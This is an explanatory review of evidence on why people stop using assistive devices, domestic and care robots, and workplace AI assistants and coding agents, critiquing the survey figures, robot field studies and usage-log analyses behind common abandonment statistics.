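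The period covered by the figure has also changed. In their summary for Atlas of Science, the Italian researchers describe a general agreement that about 30% of users have abandoned a device one year after receiving it, and say that people use 30% as the line between low and high abandonment. *The use of evidence-based guidance to enable reliable and accurate measurements*, a paper on measuring homes for equipment, also gives about 30% at one year as the commonly reported rate. But the 29.3% from the 1993 survey was not a one-year rate, because the survey included devices that people had owned for more than five years. Other surveys may have contributed to the 30% rule of thumb, but it is a poor benchmark for a service that measures abandonment after seven months, and a worse one for a software company that counts idle accounts after thirty days.

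A much higher figure, 78%, is often repeated for hearing aids. Petrie and colleagues give it as the top of the range, citing a 1996 book by Scherer and a 1999 conference paper by Martin and McCormack. *Psychosocial Impact of Assistive Devices and Other Technologies* (2021) also reports rates of up to 78%. *From abandonment to adoption* calls the figure contemporary, but if it is the same one, it is more than 25 years old. Because 78% is the highest reported rate, it is little help in estimating the usual one. In the Italian survey, the rate for hearing devices was 22.4%.

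The same article calls the basic literature on abandonment limited and outdated. It cites a 2018 finding that after three months people had given up only 17% of the magnifiers, filters and similar aids they got from a low-vision clinic. It also notes that research on abandoned apps is especially scarce, even though 87% of blind people and people with low vision are interested in AI assistants.

### Recording use as it happens

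Petrie and colleagues argue that researchers should stop relying only on what people remember. They write that when someone abandons a device, the only record is usually a narrative account, sometimes from long afterwards. Their project planned to combine sensors that track the use of wheelchairs, walkers and artificial legs with two phone apps that ask users about that use.

One app sends a questionnaire seven times a day, at unpredictable moments at least an hour apart, during hours the person has chosen. Each questionnaire takes no more than two minutes. The person reports what they were doing just before the prompt, whether they were using the device, and whether they had any problem with it. They also rate their mood and tiredness. The other app lets the person report a problem in their own words when it occurs.

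The question about activity makes the answers far more useful than a record of use alone. A sensor can detect that a walker has not moved all afternoon, but the questionnaire can distinguish someone who was watching television from someone who was walking around the kitchen holding on to the furniture. Only the second person was doing without a device they might have needed. Unlike the problem-reporting app, the prompts also catch non-use without relying on anyone to complain.

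In pilots of the apps, people found the questions quick and easy to answer, but phones in power-saving mode delivered the prompts late or not at all. A missing answer might therefore mean that the person had lost interest or that the battery was low. Petrie and colleagues published before running the field study, so their paper gives no evidence that the method predicts who will give up a device. People willing to answer 49 short questionnaires a week are also probably unusually engaged with their equipment, and someone who has already stopped using a walker has little reason to install an app about it.

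## Robots placed in homes and care facilities for months

Researchers who lend people robots know exactly who received one and can return every few weeks to see whether anyone still uses it. By contrast, people who gave up a device ten years ago can only explain why from memory. Most of these lending studies have been small, and many used robots far less capable than current ones. Their findings about what the robots could do are now mainly of historical interest, but their findings about how people stopped using them may stay relevant for longer.

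### A robot rabbit in 70 homes

*A phased framework for long-term user acceptance of interactive technology in domestic environments* (de Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk, 2017) describes a study that placed robots in 70 homes between October 2012 and May 2013. The robot, Karotz, was an internet-connected rabbit 30 centimetres tall that read out news and weather, played the radio, gave reminders and responded to voice commands. It spoke no Dutch, so participants had to know some English or German.

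The researchers asked 21 of the households for repeated interviews, and fewer took part as the months passed.

| Time of interview | Households interviewed |
|---|---|
| Two weeks before the robot arrived | 21 |
| The day it arrived | 21 |
| Two weeks later | 18 |
| One month later | 17 |
| Two months later | 13 |
| Six months later | 7 |

Two-thirds of the households had left the study by the end. About 19% left in the first month and 24% of the rest in the second, and after that the loss averaged about 14% a month. The researchers attribute the dropout to a gap between what people expected of the robot and what it did, though some households may have missed interviews for other reasons. Households that completed all the interviews and questionnaires could keep the robot, which gave people who liked it more reason to stay in the study than people who had stopped using it.

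People stopped using the robot for different reasons at different stages. In *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?* (2017), the same researchers conclude from questionnaires and interviews that a robot has to be enjoyable and easy to use to win people over at first, and useful to keep them later. The interviews show that after two weeks people were still experimenting, and some of their problems came from the robot working badly rather than from lack of practice. After two months the novelty had worn off completely, but most households had not yet formed a lasting habit. After six months, one of the few remaining participants, a 22-year-old in a student house, still called the robot a toy that becomes boring.

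A developer who talks only to people who stopped using a robot in the first two weeks will therefore probably hear about setup problems and faults, and could fix all of these without giving anyone a reason to keep using it. Karotz also competed with phones, radios and tablets that people already owned, so some may have stopped because their phone could already do everything the robot did.

*Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes* (2016), which draws on questionnaires and interviews from the 70-home study, reports that people's average opinion of the robot fell at first and rose after longer use. De Graaf and her co-authors link the rise to the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like something new as it becomes familiar.

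The same pattern could appear if dissatisfied people left. Suppose that, of the 13 households interviewed at two months, the seven that would stay rated the robot 4 out of 5 and the six that would leave rated it 2.5, for an average of 3.3. If the seven still rate it 4 four months later, the average rises to 4.0 even though no household changed its rating.

De Graaf and colleagues write that by the two-month interview, the people who rejected the robot had left the study and the remaining participants were more positive about its benefits. If those who left also stopped filling in questionnaires, their departure could account for some or all of the rise in the scores. It could not if they kept answering, or if the researchers compared only people who answered every time. Either way, their departure cannot explain the early fall, because losing the least satisfied people raises the average.

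There is also some evidence that people grew fonder of the robot. Emotional attachment accounted for none of the experiences people described on the day it arrived, 2% at two months and 8% at six months. At six months, most participants also expected to miss the robot if the researchers took it away. But only seven households were left by then, and they may have been the ones most likely to become attached from the start.

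### Robots that people handed back or stopped playing with

*Perceptions and experiences of Korean American older adults with companion robots* (Lee, Yun and Park, 2024) describes 41 older Korean immigrants in the United States who received Hyodol, a soft, doll-shaped robot. It reminded them to eat and take their medicine, and it could play games and tell stories using more than 10,000 recorded lines. Six people returned it within a week. After four months the other 35 could keep it for free, and 24 did and 11 gave it back.

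People who kept the robot and people who returned it gave it similar average scores for ease of use, 4.66 and 4.30 out of 5. Their overall evaluations, which combined how satisfied they were and how often and how long they used it, averaged 4.60 and 2.39. A usability questionnaire would therefore not have captured most of what separated the two groups. Those who returned the robot scored low overall partly because using it less automatically lowered their scores on half the questions.

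A survey of only the people who kept the robot would have overstated how much participants liked it. Those who kept it gave it an average evaluation of 4.60, compared with 3.91 for all 35 who rated it. If the six who gave up in the first week had scored the robot like the others who returned it, the average for all 41 would have been about 3.7. But the 11 who returned it at the end reported a low opinion when asked, so a survey that reached everyone would have revealed the problem without any record of returns.

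The paper's summary reports no significant difference in how warm and competent the two groups found the robot, but its comparison of the groups shows a large one (4.59 against 3.17). The comparison is probably more reliable, but it includes only 11 people who returned the robot.

*Children's Acceptance of a Domestic Social Robot* (2024) reports on a larger study of children who had less need of a robot. In it, 321 eight- and nine-year-olds each received Cozmo, a small toy robot, for eight weeks. Few rejected it outright. Most either stopped after a period of use or alternated between using and ignoring it, and acceptance fell most sharply after two to four weeks. According to the University of Amsterdam (2022), nearly 30% used it consistently throughout.

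The strongest reasons for not using Cozmo were competition from other toys and a lack of motivation to play with it. De Jong, one of the researchers, said that neither fading novelty nor disappointed expectations seemed to explain the decline in use. It is debatable whether this counts as misfit, since two weeks of entertainment may be all anyone wanted from a toy, whereas a medicine reminder abandoned that soon has failed.

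People may keep a robot without using it. *The robot that stayed* describes visits to families four years after a robot study, when only one family had parted with the robot. Some families still interacted with it every day, while in other homes it was merely there. The 24 people who kept Hyodol may likewise include some who later stopped using it but liked having it around.

### Three robots in a Japanese care home

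The anthropologist James Wright spent seven months in a Japanese care home, watching how staff worked before robots arrived and what happened afterwards. He describes the results in his 2023 book *Robots Won't Save Japan*. The home tried Hug, a machine that helps lift people; Paro, a robotic seal that responds to sound and touch; and Pepper, a humanoid robot that gestures and can monitor people's movements.

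Of the three robots, Hug seemed the most likely to succeed. According to Marshall (2023), in *Review of Wright, James. Robots Won't Save Japan*, 86% of the staff complained of back pain, and they had to lift each resident who needed it eight times a day. But in *Relatives and Robots*, an interview published by AAGE, an association of anthropologists who study ageing, Wright says that staff rejected Hug perhaps more than either of the other robots. They wanted to care for people with their own hands and found it disrespectful to move residents by machine, "like a piece of luggage", as one put it.

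By the earlier reasoning about stopping, this is strong evidence of misfit, because the need recurred every day and the alternative hurt people's backs. Yet the robot may have been good at lifting. *Reduction of multiple-caregiver assistance* (2022), a study of another lifting device, cites earlier research suggesting that Hug reduces the physical burden on care workers. A survey asking staff whether they had back pain and wanted help with it would probably have predicted that they would use the robot, but it might have missed what lifting someone by hand meant to them.

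The robots also created work for staff, who had to clean, store, maintain, update and move them. Wright found that this tended to displace the skilled part of the job, talking to residents and getting to know them. Marshall reports that the robots were of little value to residents unless staff joined in. Staff found them more trouble than they were worth, and managers found them too expensive because they neither replaced workers nor saved them time. The robots were eventually removed from the home.

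The staff were not against technology in general. They kept records on iPads, and the home later adopted robot vacuum cleaners, which took over the floor cleaning nobody wanted to do.

Hundt (2024), in *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?*, largely supports Wright's account, including the extra work and the eventual return of the robots. But he argues that the book's own descriptions of residents suggest that Paro, the robot seal, might do better than either the staff or Wright indicated. Because he is reinterpreting Wright's observations, his argument can't settle how much residents gained, but staff may have stopped using a robot that suited some of them. Staff did the extra work and decided whether to use Paro, and many of the residents who might have enjoyed it had dementia and would have found it hard to object.

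Wright's account covers one home, and the robots he saw were early products. Newer robots can hold a much better conversation than Pepper could, but someone still has to clean and move them. Marshall, citing the book, reports that only about 10% of Japanese elder-care institutions had introduced care robots, and that fewer than half the care staff there found them useful.

### Staff who continued and staff who stopped

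In *Factors influencing the continued use of communication robots*, Fujii, Takechi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 44 staff at medical and care facilities that owned robots designed to talk or interact with people. They compared staff who had continued to use the robots with staff who had not. About 60% of the facilities were not making adequate use of their robots.

Continued use was related to several factors, including the robot's voice and appearance, staff members' professional self-esteem, and how much they expected the robot to reduce their workload. Two other factors directly concern misfit. These were how hard it was to find residents whom the robot suited and whether staff had to help residents interact with it. Fujii and colleagues suggest that both create work, which leads staff to use the robots less. This agrees with what Wright saw, but a single questionnaire can't show whether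 these difficulties came before or after the reduced use.

Some facilities may stop using a robot too soon to see its full benefits. For *Longitudinal changes following the introduction of socially assistive robots in nursing homes* (2024), Otaka, Sato and colleagues interviewed nine staff from two homes, one with long experience of the robots and one new to them. The experienced staff described a chain of effects: residents' mental state improved, staff noticed, their own mood and behaviour changed, and the work became less of a burden. Staff at the newer home described only disconnected parts of this chain. The researchers conclude that people can recognise all the benefits only after using a robot for more than several months.

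If they are right, someone who gives up in the second month may be abandoning a system that would have suited them. But despite its title, the study compared two different homes instead of following one over time, so there is another possible explanation. Homes where a robot doesn't help tend to get rid of it, so a home that has used one for a long time is likely to be one where it worked. Researchers would have to follow a group of new homes, including any that give up, to tell the two explanations apart.

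### Evidence that care robots help

Surveys of many nursing homes give a more favourable picture. In *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, updated in 2026, Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues analysed a nationally representative 2017 survey of Japanese nursing homes. Simply comparing homes with and without robots would be misleading, because well-run homes may be more likely both to buy robots and to keep their staff. The researchers therefore used differences in how many robots each prefecture planned to subsidise, arguing that these plans affected whether a home bought robots but had little else to do with its staffing.

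In this analysis, adopting robots made it easier for homes to retain staff and increased the number of care workers and nurses on flexible contracts. The Robot Report's *Robots in nursing homes can improve patient care, employee retention, finds study* (2025) describes related research led by Yong Suk Lee, one of Eggleston's co-authors, using surveys from 2020 and 2022. The research linked robots to fewer staff quitting and less use of restraints on residents.

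These results conflict with Wright's less than they seem to. The surveys covered lifting and mobility robots as well as monitoring equipment such as bed sensors, which can run without staff bringing them to residents. They also measured whether a home had adopted robots, which doesn't show how much staff used them. *Reduction of multiple-caregiver assistance* cites a Japanese government survey in which facilities that owned transfer robots, which help move people between bed and wheelchair, were as likely to use them infrequently as frequently. If the robots help only where staff use them frequently, the benefit in those homes would be about twice the average for all the homes that own them.

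The same paper follows a successful transfer robot, Resyone, for more than 11 months. Resyone is an electric bed, half of which detaches to become a wheelchair. A nursing facility installed it for a man in his early eighties, and 17 care workers used it. Before it arrived, about 60% of his transfers needed two people. That share fell to 22% after three weeks and to zero after 11 months.

Staff used the robot for every transfer in both later surveys, but this is weak evidence that they liked it, since it had replaced the man's bed. After three weeks, only 38% of the staff who answered agreed or somewhat agreed that it let them give effective help, rising to 62% after 11 months. Some still had complaints, for instance that the 50-kilogram wheelchair could not cross a 5-millimetre step. A usage log would have missed the doubts that staff reported in the questionnaire.

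The questionnaire also had no neutral option, because the overwhelming majority of people had chosen it in the researchers' earlier surveys about care robots in Japanese nursing facilities. A developer can therefore learn very little from a satisfaction survey even when everyone answers. The study covered one resident and one robot, so it shows that long use can succeed but not how often.

### Non-users who liked the robot

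Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026), in *Co-STAR*, put a talking robot with a tablet in the homes of nine people with dementia for a week. The robot led half-hour sessions of cognitive stimulation therapy, which uses pictures, sayings and conversation to exercise memory and language. The researchers asked for one session a day and recorded why participants missed days. Participants missed 37 of the 63 possible days.

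| Reason | Days missed |
|---|---|
| No carer available to help | 10 |
| Technical failure | 8 |
| Loss of interest | 7 |
| Difficulty using the tablet | 6 |
| Other commitments | 6 |

Georgia, a 78-year-old former doctor, completed one session, which lasted 65 minutes because she gave such detailed answers. She had no trouble with the technology, and her reasons for stopping had little to do with the robot. Her grandchildren were visiting and she had recently moved house. She had thought the robot would stay for a month and asked to have it back once the children were at school again. However, she found some of the content repetitive, and asking for a robot is easier than using it, so it isn't certain that she would have used it the following month.

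Benjamin, aged 59, also completed one session. After that the robot kept losing its connection to his home Wi-Fi, and his partner struggled with the tablet. Their session counts would have looked much alike, but Georgia needed a free month and Benjamin needed a more reliable system. Like Georgia, Benjamin asked to keep the robot for longer, so wanting it didn't distinguish them either.

Henry, aged 98, never used the robot. He lived alone and depended on his children to start a session, but they visited only occasionally. He had also told the researchers he was "not sure" he could trust a robot. His non-use is probably a case of misfit even if he would have enjoyed the sessions, because a robot that needs a carer's help doesn't suit someone who rarely has a carer around. Many of the other days missed for lack of a carer are probably cases of misfit too, since the researchers built the robot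 partly because carers have too little time to give the therapy themselves.

The average usability score was 80.8 out of 100, well above the usual average of 68, but it came from only six people. Henry was left out because he had completed no sessions, while Benjamin and another participant, Martha, missed the final questionnaire because of travel or scheduling. Together, the three completed only four of the group's 31 sessions. On the pessimistic assumption that all three would have given a score of 40, the lowest anyone else gave, the average would have been 67, just below the usual average.

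Akinrintoyo and Salomons note that six of the nine completed at least two sessions in the week, whereas only 40% of pairs managed two a week in an earlier trial of therapy given by carers. A one-week trial probably overstates how much people would keep using the robot, because the children with Cozmo were mostly still playing with it after a week and lost interest later.

### What repeated visits add to memory

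Long studies can pick up behaviour that people don't notice in themselves. *Robots in the Wild*, an early study, gave robot vacuum cleaners to 30 households and made 149 visits over six months. The study needed ways to learn about routines that the owners were becoming less conscious of. People who lose track of a routine while it is still going on are unlikely to describe accurately, years later, how it faded.

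People may also misreport how much they use a robot. The Cozmo researchers compared children's reports with observational data and found that the reports captured the general pattern well but were imprecise about actual use. *Mixed-Method Long-Term Robot Usage* combines usage data with older adults' accounts of living with a robot for between one month and a year, and it lists guilt among the factors that affected use. Someone who feels guilty about neglecting a robot may understate the neglect in an interview, so it helps to check the usage log too.

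Repeated visits have a drawback because each one may remind people that the robot is there and prompt them to use it. De Graaf and colleagues point out that their volunteers had the robot for free, so their reasons for accepting or rejecting it may differ from those of people who pay.

These studies are so small that they are better at finding reasons for non-use than at showing how common each reason is. Fourteen of the 21 Karotz households had left the interviews by six months. Even if the 21 were a random sample of all households, the true share could be from about 43% to 85%. The number who left because the robot didn't suit them is even less certain, because it depends on why each of the 14 households left.

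## Surveys of workers and other users who avoid AI tools

Many employers have given staff AI tools, and survey companies have asked thousands of workers whether they use them. These samples are far larger than those in any of the robot studies, but the answers are self-reported, and the company asking often sells help with getting staff to use software.

### Do 80% of workers reject AI?

WalkMe's *The State of Digital Adoption 2026* (2026) reports online surveys of 1,700 senior leaders and 2,050 office and hybrid workers at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. WalkMe, a subsidiary of the software company SAP, sells software that runs on top of an employer's other programs and guides staff through them. It benefits if employers believe they have paid for tools that their staff don't use, and its report ends with an invitation to request a demonstration.

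According to WalkMe's press release *Enterprises Lose 51 Workdays Per Employee to Technology Friction Annually* (2026), in the past 30 days 54% of workers had bypassed AI tools at least once and done a task by hand, and "a further 33%" had not used AI at all. In the Fortune article *White-collar workers are quietly rebelling against AI*, Lichtenberg (2026) added these figures together and wrote that roughly eight in ten workers were avoiding or rejecting the technology. In Fortune's headline, this became 80% who "outright refuse adoption mandates". Lichtenberg repeated the sum a week later in *Most of you are rejecting AI* (2026).

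The 54% of workers who bypassed AI during the month and the 33% who have never used it add up to 87%, but this total doesn't measure rejection of AI. Someone who uses an assistant for 200 tasks a month and does one more by hand counts as having bypassed it. According to WalkMe's report, over half of workers use AI at least weekly. If 33% have never used it, the weekly users and those who bypassed it are all among the other 67%. At least 37% of workers (50 + 54 − 67) therefore did both, which is at least two-thirds of those who bypassed AI.

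The figures may overlap, in which case they can't be added. The press release mentions AI tools, but the full report describes more than half of workers abandoning their "enterprise tools", which could mean any workplace software. If the question covered all software, the 54% could include people who have never used AI, and the combined share could be anywhere from 54% to 87%.

WalkMe's report also describes the third who have never used AI as people nobody has reached, rather than people who are resisting. Some of them may have no AI tool at work, and those people would fall outside this report's definition of non-users.

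The survey is more useful on partial avoidance. It found that 28% of workers stop using AI mid-task when it loses track of what they are doing, and 37% skip it because they would have to move data between programs by hand. These answers are decent evidence that the tools fit the work poorly, since the workers still had the task to do and blamed the tool. WalkMe's product is meant to solve these problems, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

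### Reasons people give for holding out

In a February 2026 study of 23,717 US employees, the polling company Gallup asked people why they were not using AI. Kemp reports the study in *AI in the Workplace*. The answers below come only from people whose employers make AI tools available, so the never-users among them fit the definition of non-use.

| Reason | Non-users | Infrequent users |
|---|---|---|
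| They prefer to keep working as they do now | 46% | 36% |
| They worry about data privacy, security or compliance | 43% | 38% |
| They are ethically opposed to using AI | 43% | 25% |
| They do not believe AI can help with their work | 39% | 22% |

The last reason is the closest to misfit, and most non-users did not give it. Many non-users have presumably never tried AI at work, so the 22% of infrequent users who gave this reason are probably better informed. Kemp notes that current AI is less relevant to some occupations, so many people who gave this reason may be right.

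A preference for existing habits is harder to interpret. It could be inertia, or it could be misfit if the old way works better. The non-users' percentages add up to 171%, so people often gave more than one reason. If a developer persuaded a non-user that the assistant was useful, the person might still object to it on principle.

Kemp also reports that 88% of employees who strongly agree that AI integrates well with their systems use it frequently, compared with 55% of those who do not strongly agree. This suggests that integration matters, but the comparison probably leaves out most non-users. Both figures are higher than the 46% of staff without management duties who use AI frequently, which would be hard to explain if Gallup had asked everyone the question. Frequent use may also lead people to find ways to integrate AI.

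Support from managers had a similar association with use. Of the employees who strongly agreed that their manager supports AI use, 78% used it frequently, compared with 44% of the rest. Gallup sells management advice, so it also has an interest in this finding, though a less direct one than WalkMe's.

### How many people fall back

One-off surveys can't distinguish someone who gave up on AI from someone who never started. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026), a working paper from the CESifo research network, uses a Gallup panel that surveys the same people repeatedly and covers more than 30,000 US employees between 2023 and early 2026. Frequent AI use grew from under 10% to over 27% in that time.

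Makridis sorted people into three groups. Frequent users used AI at least a few times a week, and occasional users a few times a month or a few times a year. He counted everyone else as "never", including people who used it once a year. The table tracks the same people from one survey to the next.

| Use at one survey | Never at the next | Occasional at the next | Frequent at the next |
|---|---|---|---|
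| Never | 75.4% | 16.2% | 8.4% |
| Occasional | 17.5% | 54.6% | 27.9% |
| Frequent | 7.1% | 15.5% | 77.3% |

More than a fifth of frequent users had cut back or stopped by the next survey. About one in six occasional users had stopped, while a larger share had become frequent users.

Of the 46,067 comparisons, 13.5% show someone taking up AI and 5.5% show someone stopping. Makridis correctly concludes that adoption outpaces abandonment, but the 5.5% understates how often users stop, because the total includes people who were not using AI. His percentages imply that about 45% of the comparisons began with someone who was using AI, so about 12% of users stopped between one survey and the next.

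This is not a monthly or yearly rate, because Gallup asked about AI once a year until 2025 and then every quarter, so the time between two answers varies. Some of the changes are also tiny, since someone who goes from using AI twice a year to once a year moves from "occasional" to "never". But the question covers AI in general, so a person who switches from one assistant to another isn't counted as stopping. The abandonment rate for any particular product is probably higher.

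Makridis cites research showing that AI programs can pose as people in online surveys and pass the usual checks. Gallup recruits its panel by random sampling, so this is less of a worry than in a survey that anyone can join online.

The results also suggest that non-use depends partly on the employer. Workers who said their employer had a clear AI strategy were about 27 percentage points more likely to use AI frequently, even after Makridis adjusted for factors such as age and sex. Among workers who saw no clear strategy, frequent use was associated with slightly more burnout, so frequent use doesn't guarantee that a tool helps people.

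### Unapproved tools

A worker who never opens the official assistant may be using a different one. In WalkMe's survey, 45% of workers had, in the past 30 days, used AI tools that their employer had not approved. Suppose 40 people leave their licences for an office assistant idle. If they use unapproved tools at that rate, 18 of them are still using AI for work, and a developer who assumed that none of the 40 had a use for AI would be wrong about those 18.

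The 45% is uncertain, partly because 34% of workers in the same survey did not know which tools their employer approves and could easily be wrong about whether they had used an unapproved one. The figure also includes people who use both an approved tool and an unapproved one, and who therefore have not abandoned the approved tool.

Lichtenberg cites an older claim, from an MIT study, that employees at more than 90% of companies were using personal chatbot accounts for work. This is a share of companies, so a firm with 10,000 staff could count even if only a handful of them used one. Only 40% of the companies had an official subscription, and the rest may have had no approved assistant for employees to avoid. The study appears to be the Project NANDA report, which, according to Makridis, drew on interviews with people from 52 organisations and a survey of 153 senior leaders at industry conferences.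 Those interviews and survey responses are thin evidence for what ordinary employees do.

People may turn to an unapproved tool because it does the job better, which would suggest that the approved one is a poor fit. They may also just prefer the chatbot they use at home. When WalkMe asked workers why they had abandoned approved tools, 30% said the tool did not understand their task, and 29% said they had lacked the guidance to use it well. If these answers are accurate, poor performance and poor training matter about equally, though the survey doesn't show how many of these workers switched to unapproved tools.

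### Use for show

Employers can hide non-use by rewarding people for using AI or punishing them for not using it. The best evidence comes from *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a study of a Chinese medical-device company. In March 2025 the company opened an AI assistant to about 5,000 staff. The assistant could search technical documents, customer records and regulations, and could cut the time a salesperson needed to prepare for a hospital visit from 40 to 60 minutes to about ten. After a month only 14.8% of staff had tried it.

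The company then required everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month. Staff who missed the target got a warning, and those who missed it repeatedly faced a fine of about 2% of average monthly pay. In April, 31.2% of staff used the assistant for the first time, and another 9.1% did so in May.

The researchers had the text of every query, so they could see how people used the assistant. Among those who used it, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and 95% submitted no more than 220. Queries surged towards the end of each month. About 31% of queries repeated the same person's earlier queries or had nothing to do with work. The true share of queries made for show may well be higher, because the count of repeats included only exact matches, and a pointless question about a real product would have counted as work.

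In July 2025 headquarters halved the target to 100, but it announced the change in a memo that some branches did not treat as binding. Nineteen branches switched at once, others switched later and 15 kept the old target until the end of the year. Gong and colleagues could therefore compare staff under the old and new targets in the same month. The lower target cut queries by about 30%, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the decline. Work-related queries that were not repeats hardly changed. Among sales staff, monthly sales rose by 7%.

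A developer who saw only the number of queries would have mistaken the jump in April for people discovering that the assistant suited them, and the fall after July for the start of abandonment. In between, people whom the assistant did not suit would have looked like active users, because they submitted about 200 queries a month like everyone else.

Something similar happened at Amazon. The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards* describes a company target for more than 80% of developers to use AI each week, and a leaderboard that ranked staff by their use of tokens, the small pieces of text that an AI system reads and writes. Some employees automated unnecessary tasks to climb it. According to HCAMag's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'*, Amazon responded that the leaderboard was "not a formal or approved tool" and that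 a group of employees had built it. There is no count of how many people gamed the leaderboard, so the case shows only that some employees did so.

Transport Topics' *Companies Dial Back AI Use After Earlier Push to Experiment* reports other forms of pressure, with Accenture and Coinbase telling staff that failing to embrace AI could harm their careers, and Starbucks tying a quarter of its technology staff's bonuses to departmental goals that include AI adoption. People under such pressure may also mislead whoever asks about their AI use. In another survey by WalkMe, 28.3% of employees admitted to pretending to know about AI in a meeting, down from 45.2% a year earlier. But 32.5% had passed off AI-generated work as their own, so some people hide their use of AI while others exaggerate it.

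### Spending limits

By mid-2026 some of the same employers were trying to reduce AI use. A Bain & Company consultant says in ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades* (2026) that large clients' token spending had been doubling almost every other month. Constantin (2026), in *Tokenminimizing*, reports that AT&T had begun limiting some employees' access to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and that Meta was cutting staff spending on AI tools. Walmart capped the use of its own AI agent, according to Transport Topics, and Uber limited each employee's spending on certain coding tools to $1,500 a month per tool.

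These limits create non-use unrelated to the tool's quality. An engineer who uses $150 worth of a coding tool every working day would reach a $1,500 monthly limit after ten days, and the log would show no use for the rest of the month, about half of its working days. A colleague who finds the tool mediocre and uses $20 worth a day would never reach the limit and would appear in the log every working day.

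A limit of this kind affects the heaviest users first, and they are generally the people who find the tool most useful (or who were using it for show). A sudden halt in use, usually a sign that the tool suits the person poorly, could therefore be evidence against a poor fit. If the employer withdraws access altogether, as AT&T may have done for some staff, the developer can no longer find out whether the person would have stopped anyway, a problem statisticians call censoring.

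Some non-use may continue after the limit ends. An executive at Boston Consulting Group told Transport Topics that restricting AI just as employees were getting the hang of it could be counterproductive.

### Saying that you intend to quit

Several 2026 surveys asked people who had used generative AI whether they planned to give it up. *Psychological Mechanisms of Generative AI Discontinuance Intention among Chinese K-12 Teachers* surveyed 256 schoolteachers and tested two ways emotions might lead them to quit.

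One route runs through satisfaction, as in expectation-confirmation theory. Its coefficient was −0.32, so if two equally anxious teachers differed by one standard deviation in satisfaction, the more satisfied one would score about a third of a standard deviation lower on intention to quit. The other route runs through what the researchers call AI anxiety. They asked teachers whether using generative AI for teaching made them uneasy or nervous, and whether relying on it worried them. The coefficient for anxiety was 0.46, so more anxious teachers were more inclined to quit.

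Teachers were more anxious if they worried about pupils' privacy (0.21), did not understand how the AI produced its answers (0.25) or thought it made things up (0.34). Anxiety and misfit can therefore overlap. A tool that invents facts suits a history teacher badly, and it is sensible for the teacher to worry about relying on it.

On these numbers, a satisfaction survey could miss some of the teachers who want to quit. A teacher one standard deviation above average on both satisfaction and anxiety would be slightly more inclined to quit than the average teacher (0.46 − 0.32 = 0.14). But the two coefficients have standard errors of 0.07 and 0.08, so the difference in their sizes could easily be due to chance.

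The researchers also found three combinations of answers that tended to go with a strong intention to quit, and all three included both high anxiety and low satisfaction. This somewhat supports the use of satisfaction surveys, because most of the teachers who strongly intended to quit would have given low scores.

In Du and He's study of students learning English, however, one combination of factors linked to a strong intention to quit consisted mainly of finding AI tools complicated and feeling frustrated, without disappointed expectations. Someone who expected an AI tutor to be hard work, and found that it was, might still give up. A survey that asks only whether the tool met expectations would miss this person, but one that also asks about frustration might catch them.

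Neither study shows that anyone stopped. Both count intending to use AI less as part of intending to quit, and the average scores were close to the middle of the five-point scale (3.08 for the teachers and 2.87 for the students), so many people probably had no firm plan. Intentions may still be a useful warning. Suppose that 30 out of 100 teachers say they intend to stop, and that 12 of them do, along with 7 of the other 70. Teachers who stated the intention would be four times as likely to stop as the others (40% against 10%). But 18 of the 30 would still be using AI, and more than a third of those who stopped would not have said they intended to.

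People who gradually stop using a tool may never form an intention to stop, and employees who want to stop may have to keep using it. In both studies, the researchers recommend combining questionnaires with records of behavior, such as usage logs.

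## Usage logs of AI assistants and coding agents

A usage log doesn't depend on anyone's memory or willingness to answer a questionnaire. But someone who never opens an assistant doesn't appear in its log, so a developer can count never-users only by comparing the log with a list of everyone who had access.

### Engineers who tried a coding agent

Microsoft had such a list when it offered its software engineers Copilot CLI, a command-line AI agent, in early 2026. An engineer types an instruction, and the agent reads files, writes code and runs programs to carry it out. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, matched usage logs with personnel records to find out who tried the tool and who kept using it.

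Some earlier studies looked for users of coding agents in public code, for example by searching for the credit line that Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line agent, adds to changes by default. This search would have missed anyone who switched the line off. Murphy-Hill and colleagues instead started with every employee whose job title was software engineer. They excluded two large divisions with broad access to Claude Code, other engineers who held or had lost a Claude Code licence, and anyone who had used Copilot CLI before 5 January 2026. The remaining engineers could all have tried Copilot CLI, and none had Claude Code. They already had the coding assistant GitHub Copilot in their code editors.

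The researchers followed these engineers until 29 April and fitted two statistical models. The first estimated the chance that an engineer who had not yet used the tool would open it in a given week. An engineer who first opened it in the fourth week contributed three weeks without use, one week with use, and no later weeks. The second model covered only engineers who had tried the tool and estimated the chance that they kept using it, defined as use on at least 5 of the 14 days beginning with their first use. Both models adjusted for the calendar week and the engineer's division, so that a holiday or an unusually keen division would not distort the results.

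| Engineers compared | Odds of trying | Odds of staying |
|---|---|---|
| More than a quarter of the people under the same manager's manager used it, against none | +216% | +66% |
| Their own manager used it, against did not | +82% | +22% |
| Used Copilot in their editor on 60 or more days in the previous 13 weeks, against never | +83% | −12% to −15% |
| Created two or more pull requests (proposed code changes) a week, against none | +34% | +31% |

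The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If an engineer with no colleagues using the tool had a 2% chance of trying it in a given week, odds 216% higher would mean a chance of about 6%. If half of the engineers who had never used Copilot in their editor stayed, odds 12% to 15% lower would mean that 46% or 47% of the earlier users stayed, which is a small difference. The paper gives only changes in odds, so readers can't tell what share of engineers stayed overall.

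Having colleagues who used the tool was much more strongly linked to trying it than to continuing to use it. Seeing a colleague use an agent may be enough reason to try it, but engineers only find out afterwards whether it helps with their own work. The researchers can't rule out that similar engineers work near each other and would have tried the tool anyway.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that engineers who had used Copilot earlier were open to new AI tools but had a familiar one to fall back on. If so, many of them stopped using Copilot CLI but kept using AI to help them code, so their leaving is weak evidence that the agent suited them badly.

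Another possible explanation is that people who like AI tools may open any new one out of curiosity, whereas someone who had ignored Copilot for months probably tried the agent with a particular task in mind. Earlier Copilot users would then be less likely to stay because more of them were only having a look, not because they had an alternative. Microsoft could test whether the alternative mattered by checking whether the engineers who stopped using the agent went back to Copilot in their editors.

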